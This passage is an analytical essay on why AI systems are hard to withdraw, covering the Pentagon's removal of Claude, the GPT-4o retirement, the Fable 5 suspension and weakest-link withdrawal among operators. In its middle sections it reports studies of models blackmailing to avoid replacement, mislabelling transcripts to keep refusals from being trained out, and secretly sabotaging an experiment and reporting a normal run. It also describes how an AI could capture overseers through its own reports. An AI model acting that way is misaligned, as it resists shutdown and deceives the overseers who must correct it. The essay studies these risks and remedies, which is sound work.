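The department missed Hegseth's late-August deadline. On 10 September its technology chief, Emil Michael, said it had moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI workload away from Anthropic and would move the rest by the end of the month. He also said all the Maven work had moved "months ago", according to Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026). On 5 October, 220 days after Hegseth's order and 39 days after his deadline, the department told the BBC that it "has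 ceased the use of Anthropic products".

Several people who knew the department's work disputed parts of this account. They told the BBC that the department was still using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran. Some said staff had used it through Maven during the dispute, which is hard to reconcile with Michael's claim that the Maven work had moved months earlier. Kahn told the BBC, whose report MyJoyOnline carries, that the delay showed such systems "are not just plug and play".

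In November, an interviewer asked Michael whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he said the Pentagon was not using it "for sort of war activities", for its supply chain or for the tasks that Anthropic refuses. This answer is narrower than the October statement, so it isn't clear that all use had ended.

Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, described a much smoother change on 11 October, saying that Claude had "already been replaced" with no operational impact. Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, reports that the Pentagon was using models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. Sankar has an interest in calling the change smooth, because he credits his company's commercial growth to customers' ability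 to switch models.

He may still be right about the situation in October, after seven months of preparation. In early March, Anthropic's models were the only ones running on the department's classified systems. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that by 1 May the department had agreed to use AI from eight other technology companies on those systems. Removing Claude before those alternatives were ready would probably have been much more disruptive.

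### What the courts decided

While staff were removing Claude, Anthropic was challenging the decision in court. Hegseth had designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws, and a different court reviewed each designation. In August a federal court in California struck down one as unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements about AI, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

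Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) traces the difference to the two laws. The California court read the first law as requiring a bad motive and found that Anthropic had none. The appeals court's majority read the second as covering a supplier whose product might fail the department, whatever the supplier intended. On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. On 18 November, the government urged the full court to refuse, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

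The majority's reasons concern a customer's dependence on its supplier. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. The department feared that a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths. It dropped the claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude once it was in use, but the judges thought it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory send updates. Like the chef in Hart and Moore's example, the department had built its work around something another party controlled. It chose to pay for Claude's removal instead of accepting Anthropic's terms.

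The case is a weak test of how fast an organisation could remove a dangerous AI. The department can't have thought that Claude was likely to cause a disaster within weeks, because it kept using Claude in a war, and a low short-term risk justifies a slow removal. The case is better evidence of what happens when an organisation's leaders want to remove a system that its users want to keep. The leaders largely got their way, but the removal ran more than a month late.

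A 220-day delay in removing an AI system would give it time to carry out many harmful plans, if it had any and was able to. Staff delayed Claude's removal because they wanted to keep a useful tool, and nobody has reported that Claude used the time to make itself harder to remove.

### Huawei equipment and sixty-year-old software

Removing physical equipment has taken the United States much longer. In an Act of 2019, Congress set up a programme to reimburse telecommunications companies for replacing equipment that posed a security risk, mostly from the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE. Congress provided $1.9 billion against approved costs of $4.98 billion, according to the *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026) from the US communications regulator, the FCC. At first the FCC could cover only about 39.5 per cent of these costs, as Broadband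 Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury* notes.

The regulator borrowed the missing $3.08 billion in March 2025, and most companies then had until 8 May 2026 to finish. By mid-June 2026 they had certified 53 of 126 projects as complete, up from 13 six months earlier, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026). Most of the companies that had not finished received extensions.

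The jump from 13 to 53 suggests that lack of money had held many projects back, though the deadline probably helped too. Congress had in effect decided that pL exceeded C for the country as a whole. But the companies had to cover C themselves until somebody paid them, and they would have borne only a small part of the harm from foreign spying. Money was not the only obstacle, since about 35 per cent of companies in the latest updates reported trouble getting replacement equipment and 15 per cent reported a shortage of workers.

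Some government software has lasted longer still. *Information Technology* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, lists the 11 federal systems most in need of modernisation. They were between 23 and 60 years old, and seven had known security weaknesses. The Treasury's two systems use COBOL and assembly code, which fewer people now know how to maintain. The oldest system belonged to the Department of Defense, which had no plan to modernise it.

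The same office had listed ten such systems in 2019. Together they cost about $337 million a year to run, according to GAO's *Information Technology* (2023). By February 2025, agencies had finished modernising three of them.

An agency that looks only one year ahead can keep putting off a replacement it should make now. Suppose a system has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a $50 billion loss, and replacing it would cost $1 billion. The expected loss over one year is $0.5 billion, which is less than the replacement cost, so the agency waits every year. But because it will have to replace the system eventually, waiting a year saves only the interest on the $1 billion, about $50 million at 5 per cent. The expected loss from waiting is ten times that. If the experts retire in the meantime, replacement also becomes more expensive.

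The Huawei equipment and the COBOL programs stayed in place without becoming more powerful as a result. A program that calculates taxes can last sixty years because people need it, but it can't use their need to obtain anything else. An AI system in the same position might be able to, if it had aims of its own and enough freedom to act on them.

### The argument of "Takeover Not Required"

*Takeover Not Required*, which MIRI published as one author's view, argues that people will hand important systems over to AI and later find them too hard to take back.

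AI already saves money. In 2016, for example, Google used it to cut the energy needed to cool its servers by 40 per cent. Engineers soon come to treat a gain like that as normal and design the next system on the assumption that it will continue. Early safety researchers argued about how tightly developers would confine an advanced AI, but developers now routinely let models write and run code, often with only token supervision, because it works.

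Competition then weakens whatever supervision remains. The essay describes two hypothetical investment firms with equally good trading AIs. At one firm, a team studies each recommendation before acting on it, while the other follows its AI without checking. Once AI reliably outperforms human traders, the second firm makes much more money because it can trade far more often. The example assumes that the AI stays reliable. If it became unreliable, a firm that checks nothing could lose a great deal before anyone noticed.

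People also tend to give the most work to the best model they can get. According to the essay, the first model powerful enough to threaten humanity would therefore probably already be running much of the economy.

Once an organisation depends on AI, removing it would mean large losses. The essay describes a hospital that saves 100 lives a week without AI and 200 with it. If the hospital proposes to remove the AI, it will seem to be condemning 100 patients a week to death, even though everyone accepted the old figure a few years before. Each generation of AI increases what would be lost by switching it off. While systems are weak, a shutdown seems premature, and once they might be dangerous, experts will disagree about whether they are. Getting many operators to agree on a shutdown would also be difficult.

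In terms of the decision rule, the essay argues that C will keep rising while people dispute p, but it discusses L less. A system that runs more hospitals can save more lives, but it can also do more damage if it fails or turns hostile. If C and L both double, the threshold for switching off stays the same. For the essay's conclusion to follow from C and L alone, C would have to rise faster than L. The essay's point about disagreement is stronger, because people who can see what they would lose by removing a system, but who doubt the danger, will leave it running even when p is well above the threshold.

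### Needing AI without needing one model

An organisation that cannot do without AI may still be able to replace any particular model. The hospital in the essay can choose only between its current AI and none, but a real hospital could usually switch to another developer's model. If that model would save 190 lives a week, switching to it would mean saving 10 fewer lives a week, instead of 100 fewer with no AI.

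This difference greatly changes the threshold in the decision rule. Suppose going without AI would cost an organisation $10 billion, while changing models would cost $0.1 billion. With L at $50 billion, it should give up AI altogether only if p exceeds 20 per cent, but it should change models if p exceeds 0.2 per cent, assuming the new model is safe. A model that users can replace so cheaply has little lasting power over them, no matter how much they need the work it does.

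The essay itself offers some evidence for this. It says that most users readily switch when a better model appears, and that AI makes changing software cheaper because it can convert old data and rebuild old programs. The Pentagon also switched, though for political reasons. It gave up Claude in the same months that some military departments increased their use of OpenAI's tools, so its staff still depended on AI but no longer on Anthropic's.

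This protection is weakest when the reason for removing one model also applies to its substitutes. Developers train their models in similar ways, so a dangerous fault in one might be present in others. A newer model from the same developer is even more likely to share it. If the Pentagon had distrusted all large language models, the contracts with xAI and Google would not have helped, and it would have faced the full disruption of doing without them.

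The next-best model may also be much worse. If it saved only 110 patients a week in the hospital example, changing models would mean 90 more deaths a week, nearly as many as giving up AI. According to the essay, each major developer hopes to build a model that is better than the others at everything. If one succeeded and kept its lead, an organisation that needed AI would come close to needing that particular model. Rivals have usually caught up within months so far, but they may not always do so.

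Substitutes also need enough computing power. One customer can move from Claude to a rival overnight, but if every customer of a large developer moved at once, the rivals might not have enough chips to serve them. Even an organisation that had approved and tested a second model might then have to wait to use it.

If models from different developers cooperated to resist removal, they could in principle share the power that comes from people's dependence on them. Karnofsky's argument from numbers assumes such cooperation. Without it, each model would benefit when an organisation dropped a rival.

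Organisations can make it easier to change models by preparing before a change is needed. They can keep their own records of prompts and workflows, approve a second supplier, and practise the change while the first model still works. This would not help much with users who were emotionally attached to a particular model, since they would not see a substitute as equivalent even if it did the same work.

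## Influence over the people who can withdraw access

Users who love a particular model can't keep it running themselves, because they don't hold its credentials or pay for its servers, but they can pressure the people who do. Nearly every way of withdrawing access depends on a person to order it, carry it out or decline to renew a permission. An AI system that could influence that person could keep its access without stealing a password or defending a building.

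### Who would have to be influenced

At the furniture maker, the administrator can disable the purchasing agent's accounts, but she would normally wait for the purchasing director to tell her to. The director relies on his analysts for information about prices and deliveries. Staff who would have to take over the agent's work, customers whose orders would arrive late, and investors can't switch anything off, but they can punish the director for doing so.

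An administrator who sided with the agent could delay its removal, but the director could give the job to someone else. If the director sided with the agent, he would not order the removal. The analysts may matter most, because if they left a problem out of a memo, the director would never know he had a decision to make. The developer and the cloud company can also stop the agent, so it would have to influence them too, unless they never heard of the problem.

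### Persuasion

To argue its way out of a shutdown, an AI system would need to know who was going to decide and what worried them, and have a way to reach them. Current models are already very good at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which AI systems and people tried to persuade 6,923 participants. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100, chatted by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was human. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

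The AI systems shifted agreement by about 13 points more than the control conversation did, which was further than any group of people managed.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of an online panel | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
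| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They helped to choose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. (The last row compares them with the AI in that second experiment only.)

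The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Groups that made more checkable claims were more persuasive, whether or not the claims were true, and participants could barely tell true claims from false ones.

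In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with the control group, while 18 professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

Most of the persuasive effect wore off. In September 2026 the researchers resurveyed 2,782 participants from the first three experiments, typically ten months after they had taken part. The AI's effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. In the donation experiment, neither effect was detectable after about four and a half months.

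### Would it work on an official who had been warned?

An official deciding whether to switch off an AI is in a very different position from these participants. She knows she is dealing with an AI, and perhaps that it may be dangerous. She can ask colleagues to check what it tells her, and she may lose her job if she gets it wrong. She probably also knows the subject better, and the AI's lead was somewhat smaller among participants who already knew more about the issue.

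Warnings seem to make people harder for chatbots to persuade. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two studies in which 3,208 participants discussed politics with a chatbot instructed to persuade them. Those who had read a short warning that people can prompt chatbots to persuade or manipulate were less susceptible. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) likewise finds that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent makes it less persuasive. The content of the warning matters, though. Hackenburg and colleagues note that merely labelling a message as AI-generated has not been found to make it less persuasive.

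Other evidence is less encouraging. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a chatbot steered people's choice of book, and only 22.3 per cent of one group noticed any bias. When the researchers later explained the manipulation, the share who kept their book fell by only about 5 percentage points. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) summarises earlier research as showing that forewarning can prompt people to argue back, but that disclosure often changes their opinion of the source more than their behaviour. An official who approved a system and later learned that it had manipulated her might therefore let her approval stand.

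None of these studies tested people who could switch off the AI they were talking to. The average effects would also change decisions only in close cases. Suppose an official switches a system off if her agreement with doing so is above 60 out of 100. A 13-point drop would stop her if she started at 70, but not if she started at 90.

The effect fades, but that may not protect her much. If a conversation persuades her to wait a week, the system gains that week even if she changes her mind back within a month. The system can also repeat its case if she uses it every day, though Hackenburg and colleagues don't know whether repetition would sustain the effect. A warning is also less useful when she doesn't know that an argument came from the system, for instance because her staff had it draft a memo and sent it under their own names.

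### Attachment and the return of GPT-4o

A user can grow attached to a system that has no information about any plan to remove it. The system only has to learn how the user likes to talk, and be warm, consistent and always available. Sourbut thought such attachment might matter as much as economic need, and OpenAI's GPT-4o has since provided a test of this idea.

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and kept it as ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to Wu's *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026). On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed it for most users. Within hours, thousands of people were protesting online. OpenAI reversed its decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026), and brought the model back for paying subscribers.

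In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27 per cent expressed an attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13 per cent described relying on it for work. Many users also objected to having no choice, and posts about lost choice were associated with demands for users' rights. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they represent the most vocal users better than they represent everyone who used the model.

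Users liked GPT-4o's manner, and that was enough to put pressure on OpenAI. There is no sign that the model planned this. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites one researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its removal. Developers could produce such a model by accident if they trained it to give answers that people like. OpenAI had already withdrawn an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it made the model too flattering.

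The pressure delayed GPT-4o's retirement but did not prevent it. In September 2025 OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model during sensitive or emotional conversations, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. In November a member of OpenAI's technical staff wrote publicly that GPT-4o was "insufficiently aligned" and that he hoped it would die soon. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, 190 days after the first removal and with about two weeks' notice.

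By then, according to OpenAI (2026), only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If there were 100 million users, that would still be 100,000 people. The figure may also understate users' attachment, because only paying users could choose the model. OpenAI said it had used the protesters' feedback to make newer models warmer and their personalities more adjustable. This made GPT-4o easier to remove, but it may have transferred some of the attachment to newer models.

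OpenAI, like the Pentagon with Claude, could tolerate a slow removal because it did not expect an imminent disaster. If it had expected one, users' attachment would have been a weaker defence, since most users could influence the decision only by complaining or cancelling their subscriptions. Attachment would be a stronger defence if the attached user were the administrator.

### Shared financial interest

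The users who got GPT-4o back were paying customers, so OpenAI may also have considered its revenue. To use this kind of pressure, a system would have to identify the people whose income depended on it, and either increase that income or make sure those people noticed it.

A manager's interests can differ from the company's as much as the company's can differ from the public's. Suppose the purchasing agent saves a large company $5 million a year but has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a $1 billion loss. The company's expected loss is $10 million a year, twice what it saves, so it would be better off without the agent. But if the purchasing director receives 1 per cent of the savings as a bonus, he gains $50,000 a year from keeping it. If a disaster would cost him his job and $1 million in future earnings, his expected loss is only $10,000 a year, so he has good reason to keep the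 agent.

This would work even if the agent said nothing to him. But the bonus would protect this agent only until a rival model saved as much. A company can also take the decision away from people whose pay depends on it. That is harder when the whole company depends on the system's earnings, and then an outsider, such as a regulator, would have to act.

### Threats and the simulated blackmail tests

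A threat requires more specific knowledge. The system has to find something the official wants to keep secret or safe, contact the official privately, and have some way of carrying out the threat after losing access. In 2025 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, tested whether models would make such threats. *Agentic misalignment* describes a simulated company in which a model managed the email and could learn from it that an executive was about to replace the model and was having an affair.

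Anthropic ran the test 100 times on each of 16 models from several developers. In the main version, the model also had an instruction to promote American interests, which conflicted with the company's new strategy. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each attempted blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80 per cent and GPT-4o in 15 per cent. When Anthropic removed the conflict and left only the replacement, Opus 4 still attempted blackmail in 86 per cent of runs, but GPT-4.1 no longer did. When Anthropic removed both, no model attempted blackmail.

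The scenario was highly artificial: Anthropic had revised it repeatedly to make two of its own models misbehave, and had removed the honest alternatives, for example by making the chief executive and the rest of the board unreachable. The rates therefore don't measure how often a model would do this in an ordinary office, and Anthropic knew of no real case at the time. However, when Anthropic asked Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, it attempted blackmail in 55 per cent of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, compared with 6.5 per cent when it stated that it was a test.

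Later models have done much better on these tests. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has attempted blackmail in the evaluation. Training on examples of models declining to misbehave in similar scenarios helped only a little, but it helped much more when the examples included ethical reasoning. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) re-created the scenario with several companies' models. It also found refusals and concluded that a real test would need harder and less public scenarios.

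It is hard to know how much of this improvement would carry over to real situations. Anthropic wrote in its report on Haiku 4.5, quoted by Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, that it did not trust the results because the model often stated that it was being tested. Anthropic also says that its audits cannot yet rule out catastrophic action by a Claude model. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) mentions a case outside the laboratory in which an autonomous agent published an attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code.

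The simulated tests measured whether models would make threats, not whether people would give in to them. A real executive could tell a colleague, who could switch the system off. The threat would be strong evidence that the system was dangerous, which would make removing it easier to justify. Once a system has lost its access, it cannot publish anything unless it has already scheduled a message or has a copy or an accomplice elsewhere. Threats therefore work best against someone who decides alone whether to withdraw access and would rather lose their job than have a secret exposed.

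### Capture through information

Persuasion, attachment, money and threats all act on someone who knows there is a decision to make. The purchasing director can order the agent's removal at any time. But if he relies on the agent for reports about itself, he may never learn that he has a decision to make, because nothing he reads will give him a reason to remove it.

Suppose 5 per cent of systems like this one are dangerous, and the company should remove any system whose risk is above 2 per cent. An independent inspector catches nine in ten of the dangerous systems and never flags a safe one. About 0.5 per cent of the systems the inspector clears are dangerous, so the company can keep them. Suppose instead that each system writes its own report, and that the dangerous ones always report that all is well. An all-clear then leaves the risk at 5 per cent, and the company should remove the system.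 The all-clear is worded the same in both cases, so the company has to know who wrote it.

The agent could report the month's savings accurately and leave out the suppliers who had complained, so it would not have to lie.

Lynch and colleagues found related behaviour in simulations. In one experiment, AI judges read 18 transcripts in which a Claude model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and labelled whether it had complied. The correct label was always "no". When the prompt stated that developers would use this label to train the refusals out of future models, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4 per cent of its attempts. When the prompt reversed the consequence, it gave the wrong label in 3.3 per cent. Some Claude models still gave the wrong label even when they could decline to answer. Other developers' models made this error much less often, but the researchers had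 chosen transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend.

In another simulation, where a model disagreed with an experiment it was supposed to run, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered or blocked the work in 11 of 20 runs. In one, it replaced the experiment's key data with zeros and reported a normal, successful run. It disclosed the change only when the project leader asked whether the run had used the approved data. The only similar secret action by the other 11 models was one unauthorised backup, though many intervened openly.

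These models were mostly defending an ethical position, and the researchers had searched for scenarios that would produce failures, so the experiments are only indirect evidence that a system would hide reasons to switch it off. But they show that a model can change what it reports depending on what it expects people to do with the information, which is a serious problem if the director has no other source.

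### Remedies and their limits

The most direct remedy is information that the system can't edit. The furniture maker could get statements straight from its bank, call some suppliers each month, and keep activity logs on a machine the agent can't access. Specific questions also help, as they did with Gemini. This all takes staff time, which the company bought the agent to save, and somebody has to understand the logs.

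A second AI could do some of the checking. To counter manipulation, *LLM Wardens* (2026) proposes one that watches a person's conversation with another AI. But the mislabelling experiment suggests that a checker may share the values or faults of the model it checks. A checker from a different developer would reduce that risk but not remove it.

The company can also give several people the power to revoke access. Suppose a system has an even chance of winning over any one person. If any one of five people can switch it off, it has to win over all five separately, and its chance of keeping access is about 3 per cent. If all five must agree to switch it off, it needs to win over only one, and its chance is about 97 per cent. A committee that must be unanimous is therefore a much weaker safeguard than a single decision-maker.

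The 3 per cent figure assumes that the five people form their views independently. If they all read the same misleading report, they may all make the same mistake. Giving more people a switch also makes accidental shutoffs more frequent. If each of the five cuts off a well-behaved system by mistake once every ten years, the company will lose its agent about once every two years.

Finally, the company can decide in advance when access will end. It might suspend the agent automatically whenever a payment goes to an unapproved supplier or an outside audit is late. Threatening or persuading the director would then achieve little, because the decision would already have been made. But a rule covers only the problems people foresaw when they wrote it, and a system that knew the limits could stay just inside them. People can also ignore a rule when it becomes inconvenient, as some Pentagon staff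 did when they delayed the removal of Claude.

A permission that expires unless someone renews it is harder to ignore than one that continues until someone revokes it. If the director has to renew the agent's access every month, the agent has to win his approval each time. This protects against undue influence only if he looks at the evidence before he signs.

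## Withdrawing one model from many independent operators

If the purchasing director lets the agent's permission lapse, competitors can still use the same model, perhaps on servers run by companies he doesn't know. Withdrawing the model itself, for example because of a fault in its weights, requires stopping every operator that runs it. The number of operators depends on how the developer distributed the model.

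### Three ways to distribute a model

When a developer hosts a closed model itself, every request goes through systems it controls. It can stop the model by refusing requests, and it can check its own logs to see whether any still get through. It could not use those logs to detect a stolen copy running elsewhere.

Developers also sell closed models through cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A customer can then use the model through an account with the cloud company, without dealing with the developer. The developer can tell each cloud company to stop offering the model, and a cloud company can also stop on its own, but the model is fully withdrawn only when all of them have stopped.

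The developer of an open-weight model may know the file's download count, but this is a poor guide to the number of copies in use. One download can supply a whole company, while an automated test system may download the same file every night.

The speeds below are rough estimates of how long a withdrawal takes once somebody has decided on it.

| Distribution | Who can stop the model | How quickly | What confirms that it has stopped |
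|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, one host | The developer | Minutes | The developer's logs |
| Closed, several clouds | The developer and the clouds together | Hours, if all of them cooperate | Each company's logs, and test requests that fail |
| Open weights | Each holder, for that holder's copies only | No common deadline | Nothing reliable, since a holder may have kept a backup |

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

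Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners. Three days after the release, an order from the US government took both offline.

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one. AI Central's *Investor and Informant*, a commentator's newsletter, says Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the Treasury Secretary about this on the evening of 11 June, and that at least five other companies also contacted officials. Amazon is Anthropic's largest investor and main cloud supplier, but it also sells competing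 models, which the order did not affect.

The government's letter reached Anthropic at 5.21 pm Eastern time on 12 June. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The letter required Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

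Anthropic announced the suspension the same day, less than seven hours after the letter arrived. AM.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* reports that sessions already using Fable 5 ended with an error and new ones went to another Claude model. The Geek's *Claude Fable 5 возвращается* says Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply but gives no source. If AI Central is right about the telephone call, the whole process took about a day, starting from the first warning to a senior official.

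The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Some American organisations had regained access to Mythos 5 a few days earlier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) said the public model would return on Anthropic's own services on 1 July, and on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds "as quickly as possible". The suspension had therefore covered the clouds too, though Anthropic did not say how long each one took to stop offering the model.

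Before the model returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The company also agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

A government can evidently take a closed model off the market within hours when one company in its own country controls it. But this case was easy because customers had used Fable 5 for only three days and could switch to Anthropic's other models, unlike the Pentagon staff who had built their work around Claude. There are also no reports that Fable 5 tried to resist.

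The suspension may also have achieved very little. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could write the same exploit. AI Central reports that Moonshot released a coding version, K2.7-Code, as an open-weight model within a day of the order. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down Amazon's findings. But if Anthropic's tests are right, the government withdrew a model from hundreds of millions of people while the ability that worried it remained available in models the order did not cover.

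### The weakest link

In a 1983 article, the economist Jack Hirshleifer imagined a low-lying circular island divided into wedges. The owner of each wedge builds a dike along their own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest dike, so raising any of the others doesn't keep the island dry. Hirshleifer called this a "weakest-link" problem. Withdrawing a model is the same kind of problem if a single remaining copy could do all the harm.

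Suppose N operators receive a request to stop, and each complies with probability p, whatever the others do. The probability that they all comply is p^N. The table uses p = 0.99 and assumes the operators are all the same size.

| Operators (N) | Chance that all comply | Average number that refuse | Average share of capacity stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96% | 0.04 | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 1 | 99% |
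| 1,000 | 0.004% | 10 | 99% |

The first row roughly describes Anthropic and its three clouds. With 1,000 operators, complete withdrawal is almost impossible. Even a 50 per cent chance of it would require each operator to comply with a probability of about 99.93 per cent.

The second column can easily mislead if read without the fourth. An attempt to stop 1,000 operators will almost certainly miss a few, but on average it stops 99 per cent of the computing capacity. Large operators may also be more likely to comply, because regulators know where they are. Suppose ten companies have 90 per cent of the capacity and each complies with probability 99.9 per cent, while 990 small operators share the rest and each complies with probability 90 per cent. On average, about 99 small operators would carry on, but 98.9 per cent of the capacity would stop.

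Operators don't decide independently if they all receive the same legal order. Suppose there is a 99 per cent chance that the order is valid and every operator obeys it, and a 1 per cent chance that a court suspends it and none do. The chance that all 1,000 operators stop is then 99 per cent, compared with 0.004 per cent if each decided independently. The average capacity stopped is still 99 per cent, but there is now a 1 per cent chance that nothing stops, which was practically impossible with independent decisions.

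A national order has this effect only within one country. If the operators are in three countries, and each government independently has a 90 per cent chance of issuing an order that its operators obey, the chance of stopping them all is 73 per cent. In that case, the number of governments that have to act matters more than the number of operators.

### When stopping most copies is enough

Some harms grow with the computing power behind them. If criminals use a model to write fraudulent emails, shutting down 99 per cent of the computing power running it should prevent most of the fraud, unless the criminals switch to another model. Hirshleifer contrasted problems like this, where everybody's contributions add up, with weakest-link problems.

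Stopping almost every copy of a model may still leave too many running. If 99 per cent of Karnofsky's 300 million copies stopped, 3 million would remain, more than the US armed forces employ.

The remaining copies could also multiply. Growing back from 1 per cent to 100 per cent of the original number would take between six and seven doublings, or about seven months at one doubling a month. But each new copy would need hardware, and if cloud companies refused to rent machines for the purpose, the number might grow very slowly or not at all.

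Stopping most copies is not enough if one copy can do the damage in a single act, such as finding a flaw that lets an attacker into a power company's network. It may still slow the search for such flaws and give software companies time to repair them. Hirshleifer called a task like repair "best-shot" because only the best effort counts. One engineer who writes a good fix can give it to everyone. Withdrawal, by contrast, needs every operator to delete the model, because the others can't make up for one who keeps it.

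### Why an operator might refuse

An operator that refuses to withdraw a model may gain the customers of those that comply, so the reward for refusing grows as more operators comply. Suppose 100 operators each earn $10 million a year from a model and 99 of them withdraw it. If the last one has enough spare hardware to serve three times as many customers, refusing could bring in an extra $20 million a year, on top of the $10 million it would lose by complying. If only a few operators had withdrawn the model, there would be fewer customers to win.

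Something like this followed the order against Anthropic. AI Central reports that within 24 hours the Chinese developer Zhipu AI announced its open-weight model GLM-5.2, with no regional restrictions, and presented the ban as proof that foreign customers could not rely on American models. Its shares closed 33 per cent higher the following Monday, though investors may simply have liked the new model. Zhipu had not defied any order, but the suspension gave customers a reason to consider non-American models.

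An operator may also doubt the evidence. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic obeyed the order but called it a misunderstanding. A company outside US jurisdiction would have had much less reason to obey.

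Anthropic is working with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others to draft a common scale for such disputes. The scale would score a jailbreak (a way round a model's safeguards) on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. If the companies that host a model agreed on the scale beforehand, they would have less to argue about in an emergency. But the companies drafting it sell the models, so they have a reason to set a high threshold for withdrawal.

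Other operators are under a different government. According to AM.ee, the British minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, said the suspension had affected customers in Britain and raised the question of technological sovereignty. He pointed to a £1.1 billion government investment in AI chips. A country that builds its own computing capacity to avoid depending on American decisions can also more easily keep running a model that the United States wants to stop.

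If one remaining copy is enough to cause the harm, an operator that expects another to refuse may decide that complying is pointless. That expectation becomes more reasonable as the number of operators grows, so p may fall as N rises. The figures in the table, calculated with p fixed at 99 per cent, would then be too optimistic. This reason for refusing is much weaker when the harm depends on total capacity, because each operator that stops reduces the harm.

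### What can be done about published weights

GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters. At one byte each, they take up about 744 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary external drive. Zhipu released the model under the MIT licence, a permissive software licence with no clause that lets the developer cancel it. AI Central concludes that no government order can withdraw models released on such terms.

Running a large model at a useful speed takes a server with several expensive GPUs, and many users would rent one. A government could order websites to remove the model's weights and tell cloud companies not to offer the model. These measures might stop most of the use, even if most copies remained on private drives. They would work less well against a customer who rented a bare machine and loaded the weights privately, because the cloud company would have to inspect the machine to find out. They would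 have little effect on smaller models that run on a laptop.

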